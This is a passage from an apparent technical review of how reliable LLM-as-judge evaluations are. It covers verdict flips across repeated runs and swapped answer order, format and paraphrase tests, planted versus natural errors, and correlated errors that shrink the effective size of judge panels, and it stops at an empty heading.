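A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict on it. The median rate for a pair was only 4 percent with one judge and 6 percent with the other, but with each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs exceeded 20 percent. Yagubyan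 chose answers of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical mix of answers.

At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely next word, so its verdicts should never change. In practice, the share of verdicts that changed fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some of this variation comes from answer order, because Yagubyan also randomized which answer came first. A repeatable judge that always picked the first answer would appear to change its verdict about half the time. GPT-4.1-mini reached that rate, 50 percent, on one question at temperature 0. A repeat test has to keep the order fixed to isolate random noise.

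*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four AI judges grade ten models' answers on three benchmarks, ten times each, at temperature 0. On average, two runs disagreed on 0.13 percent of verdicts when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, and on 9.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on Arena-Hard was 4.9 percent. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 percent of the comparisons, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time.

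Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that a provider's servers process requests in batches, and rounding depends on the batch, which can change a close decision. The true rates may be higher than measured because the provider may have returned stored answers to some repeated requests, which could also partly explain Haiku's stability.

The two papers also define "flip rate" differently. Yagubyan uses the share of runs outside the majority, while Ayyagari uses the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If ten runs split seven to three, the rate is 30 percent by Yagubyan's definition and 47 percent (21 of 45 pairs) by Ayyagari's. A pass criterion therefore has to specify the formula as well as the limit.

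Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95 percent of the time. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90 percent took 15 runs. The 50-run majority is only the judge's usual verdict, so the mismatches, which Yagubyan calls "incorrect outcomes", are not necessarily errors. If a judge usually misses a bug, the majority of more runs will miss it more consistently.

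### Swapping the order

When a judge compares two answers, the tester can present them in both orders. If the judge picks answer X when X comes first and answer Y when Y comes first, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that flips on 12 percent of pairs therefore gets at least 6 percent of its verdicts wrong, averaged over both orders.

The largest set of such measurements is in *Reliability without Validity* by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges across nine providers. Their three benchmarks were MT-Bench, JudgeBench (pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They compared the verdicts with the benchmarks' labels. For most judges, they also ran each item three to five times in both orders, at temperature 0 and without reusing stored answers. They turned off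 or minimized extended reasoning in models that had it, so the results may not apply to those models with full reasoning.

The next table shows some of the results. Test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs, and position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer shown first is from 0.5. Both were measured on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Flips after a swap, MT-Bench | Flips after a swap, JudgeBench |
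|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but also had the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination in a milder form. A tester who only repeated the question would have ranked these two above Claude Opus 4.6.

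Norman and colleagues therefore propose that when a judge's test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, the tester should check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fail this check, but GPT-4o-mini would pass, even though it flips slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench and flips on 38 percent of JudgeBench pairs. It would pass because flips toward the first answer cancel flips toward the second in the position bias measure, whereas the flip rate counts both.

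The position-bias figures also don't match the flip rate if every comparison has a winner. A position bias of 0.192 would then require flips on at least 38 percent of pairs, about twice the 18.9 percent in the table. The paper may have used a different formula from the one it gives, or handled ties in a way it doesn't explain. This makes a position-bias limit of 0.10 hard to adopt, so a limit on flips is safer.

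A judge may also pass on one benchmark and fail on another. The average flip rate was 9.9 percent on MT-Bench and 17.3 percent on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate more than tripled from the first benchmark to the second, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell.

Order tests catch only some of a judge's errors. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 10.5 percent of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped, so at least 5 percent of its verdicts were wrong. About 19 percent were wrong according to the benchmark's labels. In most of its errors, it probably chose the wrong answer in both orders, which swapping cannot detect.

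### Setting a limit on flips

Suppose a tester gives a judge 200 pairs of scheduling programs in both orders, and 24 verdicts flip. The flip rate is 12 percent, above the limit of 10 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 17 percent (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions), so a judge whose true rate is within the limit could easily have produced this result.

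The tester has to decide in advance whether an unclear result counts as a pass or a fail. If passing requires evidence that the judge's flip rate is below 10 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of passing when the rate is exactly 10 percent, the judge may flip on no more than 12 of the 200 pairs. If failing requires evidence that the rate is above 10 percent, with the same risk of error, the judge fails only if it flips on at least 28. A judge with 24 flips fails under the first rule and passes under the second. The first rule makes more sense for a judge that people will rely on. More data would also help. With 120 flips in 1,000 pairs, the interval would be about 10.1 to 14.2 percent, entirely above the limit.

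The tester should also run the 200 pairs again without swapping them. If 10 verdicts change anyway, the order probably didn't cause all 24 flips. The judge still fails, but the remedy may be different. The tester can reduce random noise by averaging repeated runs, but should address a preference for the first answer by judging every pair in both orders.

### Why the limit depends on the difference to detect

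There is nothing special about 10 percent. Whether a flip rate is acceptable depends on how small a difference the evaluation has to detect.

Suppose two models write equally good programs, and a judge flips its verdict on 12 percent of pairs when their order is swapped, always favoring the program it reads first. If the tester always shows the same model first, that model wins those 12 percent plus half of the other 88 percent, or 56 percent. The distortion is 6 points, half the flip rate. That is tolerable if the tester only needs to distinguish a win rate of 70 percent from one of 50 percent, but not if the tester needs to distinguish 53 percent from 50.

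If the distortion may be at most a third of the difference to be detected, the flip rate may therefore be at most two thirds of that difference. The limit would be about 13 percent for a difference of 20 points and 2 percent for a difference of 3 points. The choice of a third is a matter of judgment. A tester who has every pair judged in both orders and averages the results can allow more flips, because the preference for the first answer then cancels out.

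Random flips shrink the measured difference between two models without favoring either one. If each verdict has a probability *e* of differing from the judge's usual verdict, independently of which model is better, a model's lead over 50 percent is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. At the 13.6 percent that Yagubyan measured, a win rate of 55 percent would appear as 53.6 percent, and the tester would need about 1.9 times as many pairs to detect the lead.

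Random flips also partly cancel out, because some change a verdict in a model's favor and others against it. Yagubyan calculates that about 14 verdicts on a 100-question benchmark would differ from the judge's usual ones, and argues that this could reverse the ranking of models up to 10 points apart. But if the flips are independent, the standard deviation of a model's number of wins is at most about 3.4. Variation of that size would reverse a gap of two or three points fairly often, but rarely a gap of ten.

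Ayyagari's rankings were less stable where the gap between models was small, even if the judge rarely changed its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about one verdict in twenty between runs, yet its top one, top three and top five sets were the same in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only about one verdict in 800 on Arena-Hard, but its top five differed in at least 36 percent of comparisons between runs because the fifth and sixth models were almost tied. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave two Llama models win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 percent and reversed their order in 4 of 10 runs.

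Even a perfectly repeatable judge couldn't reliably rank such closely matched models, because a benchmark has a limited number of prompts. A strict limit on flips therefore won't help an evaluation that has too few prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbors in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate statistically, and removing the judge's random noise left the number at 6. Ayyagari concludes that differences of less than 3 points on Arena-Hard are unreliable.

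### Changing the format, wording and length

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, has published free software that generates many of these tests automatically. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Judge Reliability Harness*. The tester supplies graded answers and the judge's instructions. A language model then rewrites the answers, and a second model can check that each rewrite has the intended effect. A person can accept, edit or reject every test item before the judge sees it. The software can test judges that give yes-or-no verdicts or graded scores. It covers judgments of written answers and, according to RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview*, of transcripts of AI agents at work.

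Three of the tests change only the layout, by altering the blank lines between paragraphs, the spaces within lines or the indentation. Others paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the answer without changing its content. The software also submits exact duplicates and plants errors.

Dev and colleagues tried it on four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench test whether models give harmful answers, PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. The next table shows how often each judge gave the expected verdict, averaged over the tests.

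| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37% | 61% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 62% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 74% | 79% | 91% |

No judge did well on everything, and Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, was at or near the top on every benchmark. But Dev and colleagues selected only ten items each from PERSUADE, HarmBench and FORTRESS, plus 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, and they call the results preliminary. If a judge passes 8 of 10 items, the 95 percent confidence interval for its pass rate runs from 49 to 94 percent.

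These pass rates also combine stability with accuracy, because the software compares the judge's verdict with a target label, not with the judge's verdict on the original. If an essay's label is 4 and the judge gives it a 3 both before and after someone changes the spacing, the judge is stable but fails the test. This probably explains why the judges passed only 38 percent of the PERSUADE tests with exact duplicates, compared with 60 percent of those with paraphrases, even though an identical copy should be at least as easy to grade consistently as a paraphrase.

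Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of format affect judges more than changes of wording. The duplicates can serve as a baseline for checking this, since they are unchanged.

| Benchmark | Exact duplicates | Three format tests | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 38% | 35–53% | 60% |
| HarmBench | 68% | 50–62% | 72% |
| FORTRESS | 83% | 73–83% | 58% |

Only the HarmBench results clearly support the conclusion. On PERSUADE, judges did about as well on the format tests as on the duplicates, or better, and on FORTRESS, paraphrasing did far more damage than formatting. To measure stability, a tester should compare each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the unaltered item.

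The expected result can also be wrong. Paraphrasing shouldn't affect whether a program is correct, but a school essay may be better written after a language model paraphrases it, and would then deserve a higher grade. This is a good reason to have people review the test items. For PERSUADE, HarmBench and FORTRESS, Dev and colleagues found nothing that needed editing.

The tester can also paraphrase the judge's instructions. Yagubyan wrote two versions with the same meaning and ran each one 20 times per judge on each of ten questions. The majority verdict differed between versions in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Some of those differences may be random noise, since 20 runs aren't always enough to establish the majority verdict on a close question.

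Results on padding are mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, at most about 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. This is reassuring but doesn't test padding directly, because longer answers may also differ in quality, and the two effects could mask each other. In Ayyagari's study, three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, where Opus's answers were 43 percent shorter. When Ayyagari kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was about as long as the baseline's, two of the three judges preferred Opus. This suggests that length affected the rankings, though the remaining prompts may also have suited Opus better. A direct test would take the same scheduling program, add a page of comments restating the code, and check whether the grade rises.

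### Planting errors

Chen and colleagues' stuck judge accepts every program, so it would pass every test described so far. A tester therefore also needs changes that ought to alter the verdict. The judge has to pass both kinds of test separately.

In RAND's version, called a label flip, a model rewrites an answer to reverse the correct verdict. On average, the four judges gave the new correct verdict 63 percent of the time on HarmBench and 50 percent of the time on FORTRESS, which is no better than chance. Some of the errors may be due to the altered answers, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them and models trained to avoid harmful content may produce a weak imitation of it. When Gemini 3 Pro raised safety errors while checking the items, GPT-4o-mini checked its own work instead.

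This difficulty was obvious on AgentHarm, where people had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that planted them, interfered. They edited only 2 of the 16 transcripts that the software had changed to comply with the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged 81 percent of the transcripts correctly, but Opus caught fewer of the planted violations (11 of 16, against Gemini's 14) and accepted more of the compliant transcripts (15 of 16, against 12).

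For graded scores, the tester can plant errors of increasing severity. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing judges on a "quality ladder", a series of answers whose quality changes by controlled amounts. The researchers also give the judge empty inputs to see what it reports when there is nothing to grade, much as an engineer measures a camera sensor's signal in the dark. For the scheduler, the ladder might be a program with no bug, one that misses deadlines only when two coincide, and one that ignores deadlines. The RAND software similarly generates essays for each grade from 1 to 6. The judges gave the exact target grade 58 to 77 percent of the time, and their grades correlated with the targets at 0.90 or higher.

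A judge that catches planted errors may still miss natural ones. RAND's instructions require a rewrite that "clearly violates the rubric", so the planted errors are meant to be easy to see. The checking step may also filter out the harder errors. If an AI model discards altered answers whose errors it can't recognize, at least one AI model can find every error that remains, and other AI judges may well find them too.

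Natural errors seem to be hard for many judges to catch. AICET, a center at the National University of Singapore, collected feedback from 14 language models on 366 faulty Python programs and had the same models check whether the feedback was right. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, most of them accepted nearly all the correct feedback but rarely rejected the wrong feedback. The project didn't plant comparable errors, so its results can't show how much easier planted errors would have been to catch.

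A tester can make that comparison by collecting wrong programs that passed earlier checks and mixing them with programs that contain planted bugs. If a judge catches 90 percent of the planted bugs but only 30 percent of the natural ones, 30 percent is the better estimate of its specificity in use. Even that may be too high, because the collection includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

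## Shared errors and the size of a panel

The classic argument for asking several judges instead of one is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each judge is right more often than not and votes independently of the others. The majority is then right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of judges grows. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right 78 percent of the time, and the majority of a panel of nine is right 90 percent of the time.

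The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If each judge is right only 30 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 10 percent of the time. This can happen on one kind of item even when the judges are right on most items overall. The first scheduling judge accepted 95 percent of correct programs but rejected only 30 percent of wrong ones. If five such judges vote independently, the majority accepts nearly every correct program but rejects only 16 percent of the wrong ones. When 90 percent of programs are correct, accuracy rises from 88.5 percent with one judge to 91.5 percent with the panel, but the panel catches only about half as many wrong programs.

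Two judges err independently if one getting an item wrong makes the other no more or less likely to get it wrong. This condition is hard for AI judges to meet because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. In the extreme case, nine identical judges all give the same opinion, so the tester learns no more from the panel than from one judge.

### The effective number of votes

To measure how far a panel falls short of independence, the tester needs items with known answers. For each judge, the tester records a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct verdict, then calculates the correlation between each pair of judges. (This correlation, φ, has the same formula as the MCC, with a second judge's errors in place of the ground truth.) If the average over all pairs is φ̄ and the panel has k judges, then

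effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

Averaging the errors of k independent judges divides the variance by k. If the judges' errors have a positive average correlation φ̄, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)φ̄ times as large as it would be with independent errors, so the panel reduces error only as much as a smaller panel of independent judges would. This formula comes from survey statistics.

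Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Number of judges | φ̄ = 0.10 | φ̄ = 0.21 | φ̄ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
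| 9 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

The middle column uses the average correlation from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) for its main set of ten judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. Ignoring correlation between judges can also make results look more certain than they are. In up to 28 percent of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only if the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent. With Kohli's correlation, treating nine judges' verdicts on 1,000 items as 9,000 independent observations would make the margin of error for the judges' average error rate about half as wide as it should be.

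The effective number of votes doesn't show how accurate the judges are, since nine judges who decide by tossing coins have nine effective votes. An average correlation also doesn't show how the errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues found that errors common to most judges affect a vote differently from errors concentrated in a smaller group, and that the two patterns favor different voting rules.

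### Nine judges from seven model families

Kohli's judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from four other families. Their main task was natural language inference, using three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two short texts and says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority of 100 human labels per item as the correct answer. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

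| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel tied with its best member on MNLI and scored below it on the other three datasets. Kohli picked the best judge with the same items used to score it, which slightly inflates that judge's score, but this probably can't explain the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

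The last row comes from a simulation. For each item, Kohli drew nine independent votes, using each judge's actual error rates on items with the same correct label and a similar level of human disagreement. Nine independent judges as accurate as the real ones would have reached 94 percent on MNLI, 22 points above the real panel.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. Their error rate on these items was therefore 9.1 percent, compared with about 0.02 percent if the judges had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, which were right only 63.1 percent of the time.

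Besides shared blind spots, differences in item difficulty could explain the correlation, because even judges who err independently on each item will make more of their errors on the hard ones. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. Difficulty that divides people therefore explains little of the correlation. The test can't distinguish a shared bias from items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

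Disputed labels are a second complication, but they seem to account for only part of the shortfall. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of those, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed.

Nine is also too high a standard for these datasets. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each item, and these panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The draws were independent for each item, so the loss of effective votes came only from differences between items. An AI panel with 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes is well below that range, but the gap is smaller than it would be with nine as the standard.

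Changing the instructions or the temperature barely affected the result. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the effective number of votes on MNLI fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

### Whether better voting rules help

Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes in other ways. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64 to 72 percent, so their votes still counted almost equally. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. That gain closed 11 percent of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges, the most either method achieved on any dataset. A third method, which sets the weights from the correlations,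 closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI.

Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and not in the voting rule is too strong. Relying on the best judge alone is also a voting rule, with all the weight on one member, and it would have closed 46 percent of the gap on SNLI. But it is hard to know which judge to rely on, because Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench.

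This helps to explain why panels looked much better in an earlier experiment. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli describes their baseline as the average individual judge. On either description, Verga and colleagues didn't compare the panel with its best member.

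Both results can be true. A majority vote cancels some of the errors that only one or two judges make, so it tends to beat a typical member. It can still lose to the best member, because the others sometimes outvote its correct verdicts. In Kohli's MNLI data, the average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time, so the panel beat the average by 4.5 points but only matched the best judge. A panel may therefore be the safer choice for a tester who has no labels and so can't tell which judge is best. A tester with labels should check whether one judge would do better.

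### What 32 judges are worth

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with a larger and newer panel from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They used the same three language-inference datasets. For a test on whether online comments are toxic, they used a different set of 32 judges. They argue that how many humans a panel is worth depends on what the panel is for.

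Suppose 60 percent of people choose one label for an item, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third. If only the majority label counts as correct, the second and third labels are equally wrong. But if the aim is to estimate how opinion divides, a perfect panel splits its votes 60-30-10, and a unanimous panel has some error even if it picks the majority label. Li, Yu and Li measured this error as the squared distance between the panel's split and the human one. On MNLI, it averaged 0.197 for the panel of 32 judges and would average 0.454 for one randomly chosen person. Averaging the labels of m people divides the one-person figure by m, so the panel did as well as 2.3 people (0.454 / 0.197).

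A third comparison measures how varied the judges' departures from the human split are, and expresses this as the number of random people who would show as much variety.

| What the comparison measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verdicts (effective number of votes) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Closeness to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
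| Variety of departures from the human split | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The first row applies to a panel that accepts or rejects programs. The second suits a moderator who wants to know how many readers would find a comment offensive. The third is useful for diagnosis but doesn't measure quality, because a judge can add variety by being wrong in a new way. Li, Yu and Li construct an example in which a panel becomes more varied while its estimate of human opinion gets worse.

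These 32 judges had slightly fewer effective votes than Kohli's nine on all three language-inference datasets. Solving the formula for correlation gives an average of 0.43 to 0.49 between their errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel. One possible reason is that the larger panel contained several versions of the same models, such as four from the Kimi series. Another is that newer models make more similar mistakes.

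### Choosing the members

The full panel of 32 beat its best member on only one of the three language-inference datasets, but smaller panels of well-chosen judges did better. The next table combines results that Li, Yu and Li report separately.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| All 32 judges | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| Five most accurate judges | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |
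| Most accurate five after up to two swaps | 74.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% |

A vote among the five most accurate judges beat the best single judge on every dataset, though by only 0.3 points on AlphaNLI. So Kohli's finding that a panel barely beats its best member, if at all, may depend on including the weaker judges.

Li, Yu and Li then looked for panels that were both more accurate and more varied than the top five or top seven, allowing at most two swaps. Choosing the most varied of these panels raised variety by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points across the four datasets. Choosing the most accurate raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points and variety by 11 to 41 percent.

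The swaps often brought in mediocre or weak judges. On SNLI, the most varied panel of seven dropped the judges ranked first and fourth for accuracy and added those ranked 30th and 32nd, yet its accuracy rose by 1.1 points. A small example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 programs, judges A and B are both wrong on programs 1 to 10, and judge C is wrong on programs 5 to 14. The majority is wrong on ten programs, the ones A and B both get wrong. If B is replaced with judge D, which is wrong on 15 programs that A and C get right, the majority is wrong only on programs 5 to 10, where A and C are both wrong, even though D is less accurate than B.

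The gains in accuracy need confirmation on new items. Li, Yu and Li chose from 3,645 candidate panels of five judges and 6,475 of seven, then scored the chosen panels on the same 1,000 items they had used to select them. A gain of 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points means one to eleven more items judged correctly, and the best of several thousand candidates would probably gain that much by chance. They acknowledge that the selected panels have not been tested independently.

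Choosing judges from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring their errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge subset. Li, Yu and Li found that limiting nine-judge panels to one member per provider raised variety by less than 3 percent.

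### Judges that resemble the models they grade

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. These percentages can't replace φ in the formula for effective votes, because φ measures whether two judges are wrong on the same items, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

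On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was 2 points higher when two models came from the same company, and 5 to 6 points higher with each increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy. A tester who selects the most accurate judges may therefore be selecting judges that make similar errors.

Shared errors also affect how a judge scores the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the graded model on 60, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge marks 64 answers as correct, and the model seems 4 points better than it is. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, they would agree on 5 of the 15, and the judge would mark 60 as correct, which is the right score. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models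 less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges that read free-text answers and decided whether they were correct. The answers came from 39 models and covered 8,707 questions. The researchers adapted Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with expected agreement, to measure similarity between models. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one according to the probabilities it assigns to the options, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies. A similarity of 0 means the two models agree no more than expected.

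Every judge that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Some of this is legitimate, because accurate judges resemble accurate models. But after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51 percent against 41. A judge that makes the same errors as the model it grades will accept that model's wrong answers, even if it doesn't favor related models.

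Excluding a model from the panel that grades it is therefore not enough, so the tester should measure the panel's specificity separately for each model it grades. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which fits the higher correlation in the newer 32-judge panel.

### High agreement without reference answers

Agreement among judges is easy to measure without labels, but *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat it as a sign of quality. Six judges scored plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools. They gave each plan a 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, such as whether it chose the right tools and put them in the right order. A program calculated the correct scores by comparing each plan with a verified solution.

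Pairs of judges gave the same score 79.1 percent of the time when they saw the verified solution and 92.6 percent of the time when they didn't. Kappa was also higher without the solution, at 0.56 compared with 0.42, but the judges' scores were further from the correct ones on most of the hard tasks. Verma and colleagues attribute the agreement to scores bunching together, because the instructions without a solution told judges to give full marks by default.

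The bunching also hid differences between the judges. On hard tasks with plans from Qwen3-32B, the six judges' alignment with the correct scores ranged from 78.1 to 84.7 percent when they saw the solution, but only from 81.1 to 81.7 percent when they didn't. Changing the default to 0.5 raised average alignment on hard tasks by 4 to 6 points for plans from the two weakest models, and by at most 1 point for plans from the other three.

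Combining the six judges didn't help much in either condition. On hard tasks, the panel matched the best single judge when the judges had the solution, and scored 79.5 percent against the best judge's 79.8 percent when they didn't.

### Letting a minority reject

If judges accept too many answers, a tester can require fewer votes to reject an answer than to accept it. The next table applies this rule to five independent judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30.

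| The panel rejects a program if | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 reject it | 99.9% | 16% |
| At least 2 of 5 reject it | 98% | 47% |
| At least 1 of 5 rejects it | 77% | 83% |
| (One judge alone) | 95% | 30% |

With a threshold of two votes, the panel is better than a single judge in both respects because its judges err independently. Five identical judges would match the bottom row at any threshold.

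*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared voting rules for AICET's 14 AI judges of feedback on faulty Python programs. Six models wrote the feedback, and human labellers marked about 7.5 percent of it invalid. Most of the judges individually rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote rejected 19.2 percent. When four votes out of 14 were enough to reject, the panel rejected 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback.

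Shared errors probably limited the gain. If 14 independent judges each rejected 20 percent of invalid feedback, a majority vote would catch about 1 percent of it, and a four-vote veto would catch about 30 percent. The actual majority vote caught far more than 1 percent, which suggests that the judges tend to notice the same faults and miss the same ones. When judges overlap in this way, lowering the number of votes needed to reject adds relatively little.

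Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The four-vote veto was off by at most 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. But the estimated share can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong. With 92.5 percent of feedback valid, the panel wrongly rejects about 4 percent of all items and wrongly accepts about 5 percent, so the mistakes nearly cancel. If only half the feedback were valid and the error rates stayed the same, the panel would put the valid share at 82 percent.

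The veto panel also let through more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own rejected 53.5 percent of it but accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback. That single judge may be the better choice for someone who wants to keep invalid feedback away from students.

The best threshold depends on the judges and the data, and Jain and colleagues note that finding it requires human labels. They chose a threshold of four votes using the same labels they used to measure the rule's performance, so the reported errors are somewhat optimistic. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) avoids choosing a threshold by accepting a generated database query only if every judge on the panel agrees. This is the strictest possible veto, but it still accepts a faulty query if all the judges miss the fault.

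### Pass criteria for a panel

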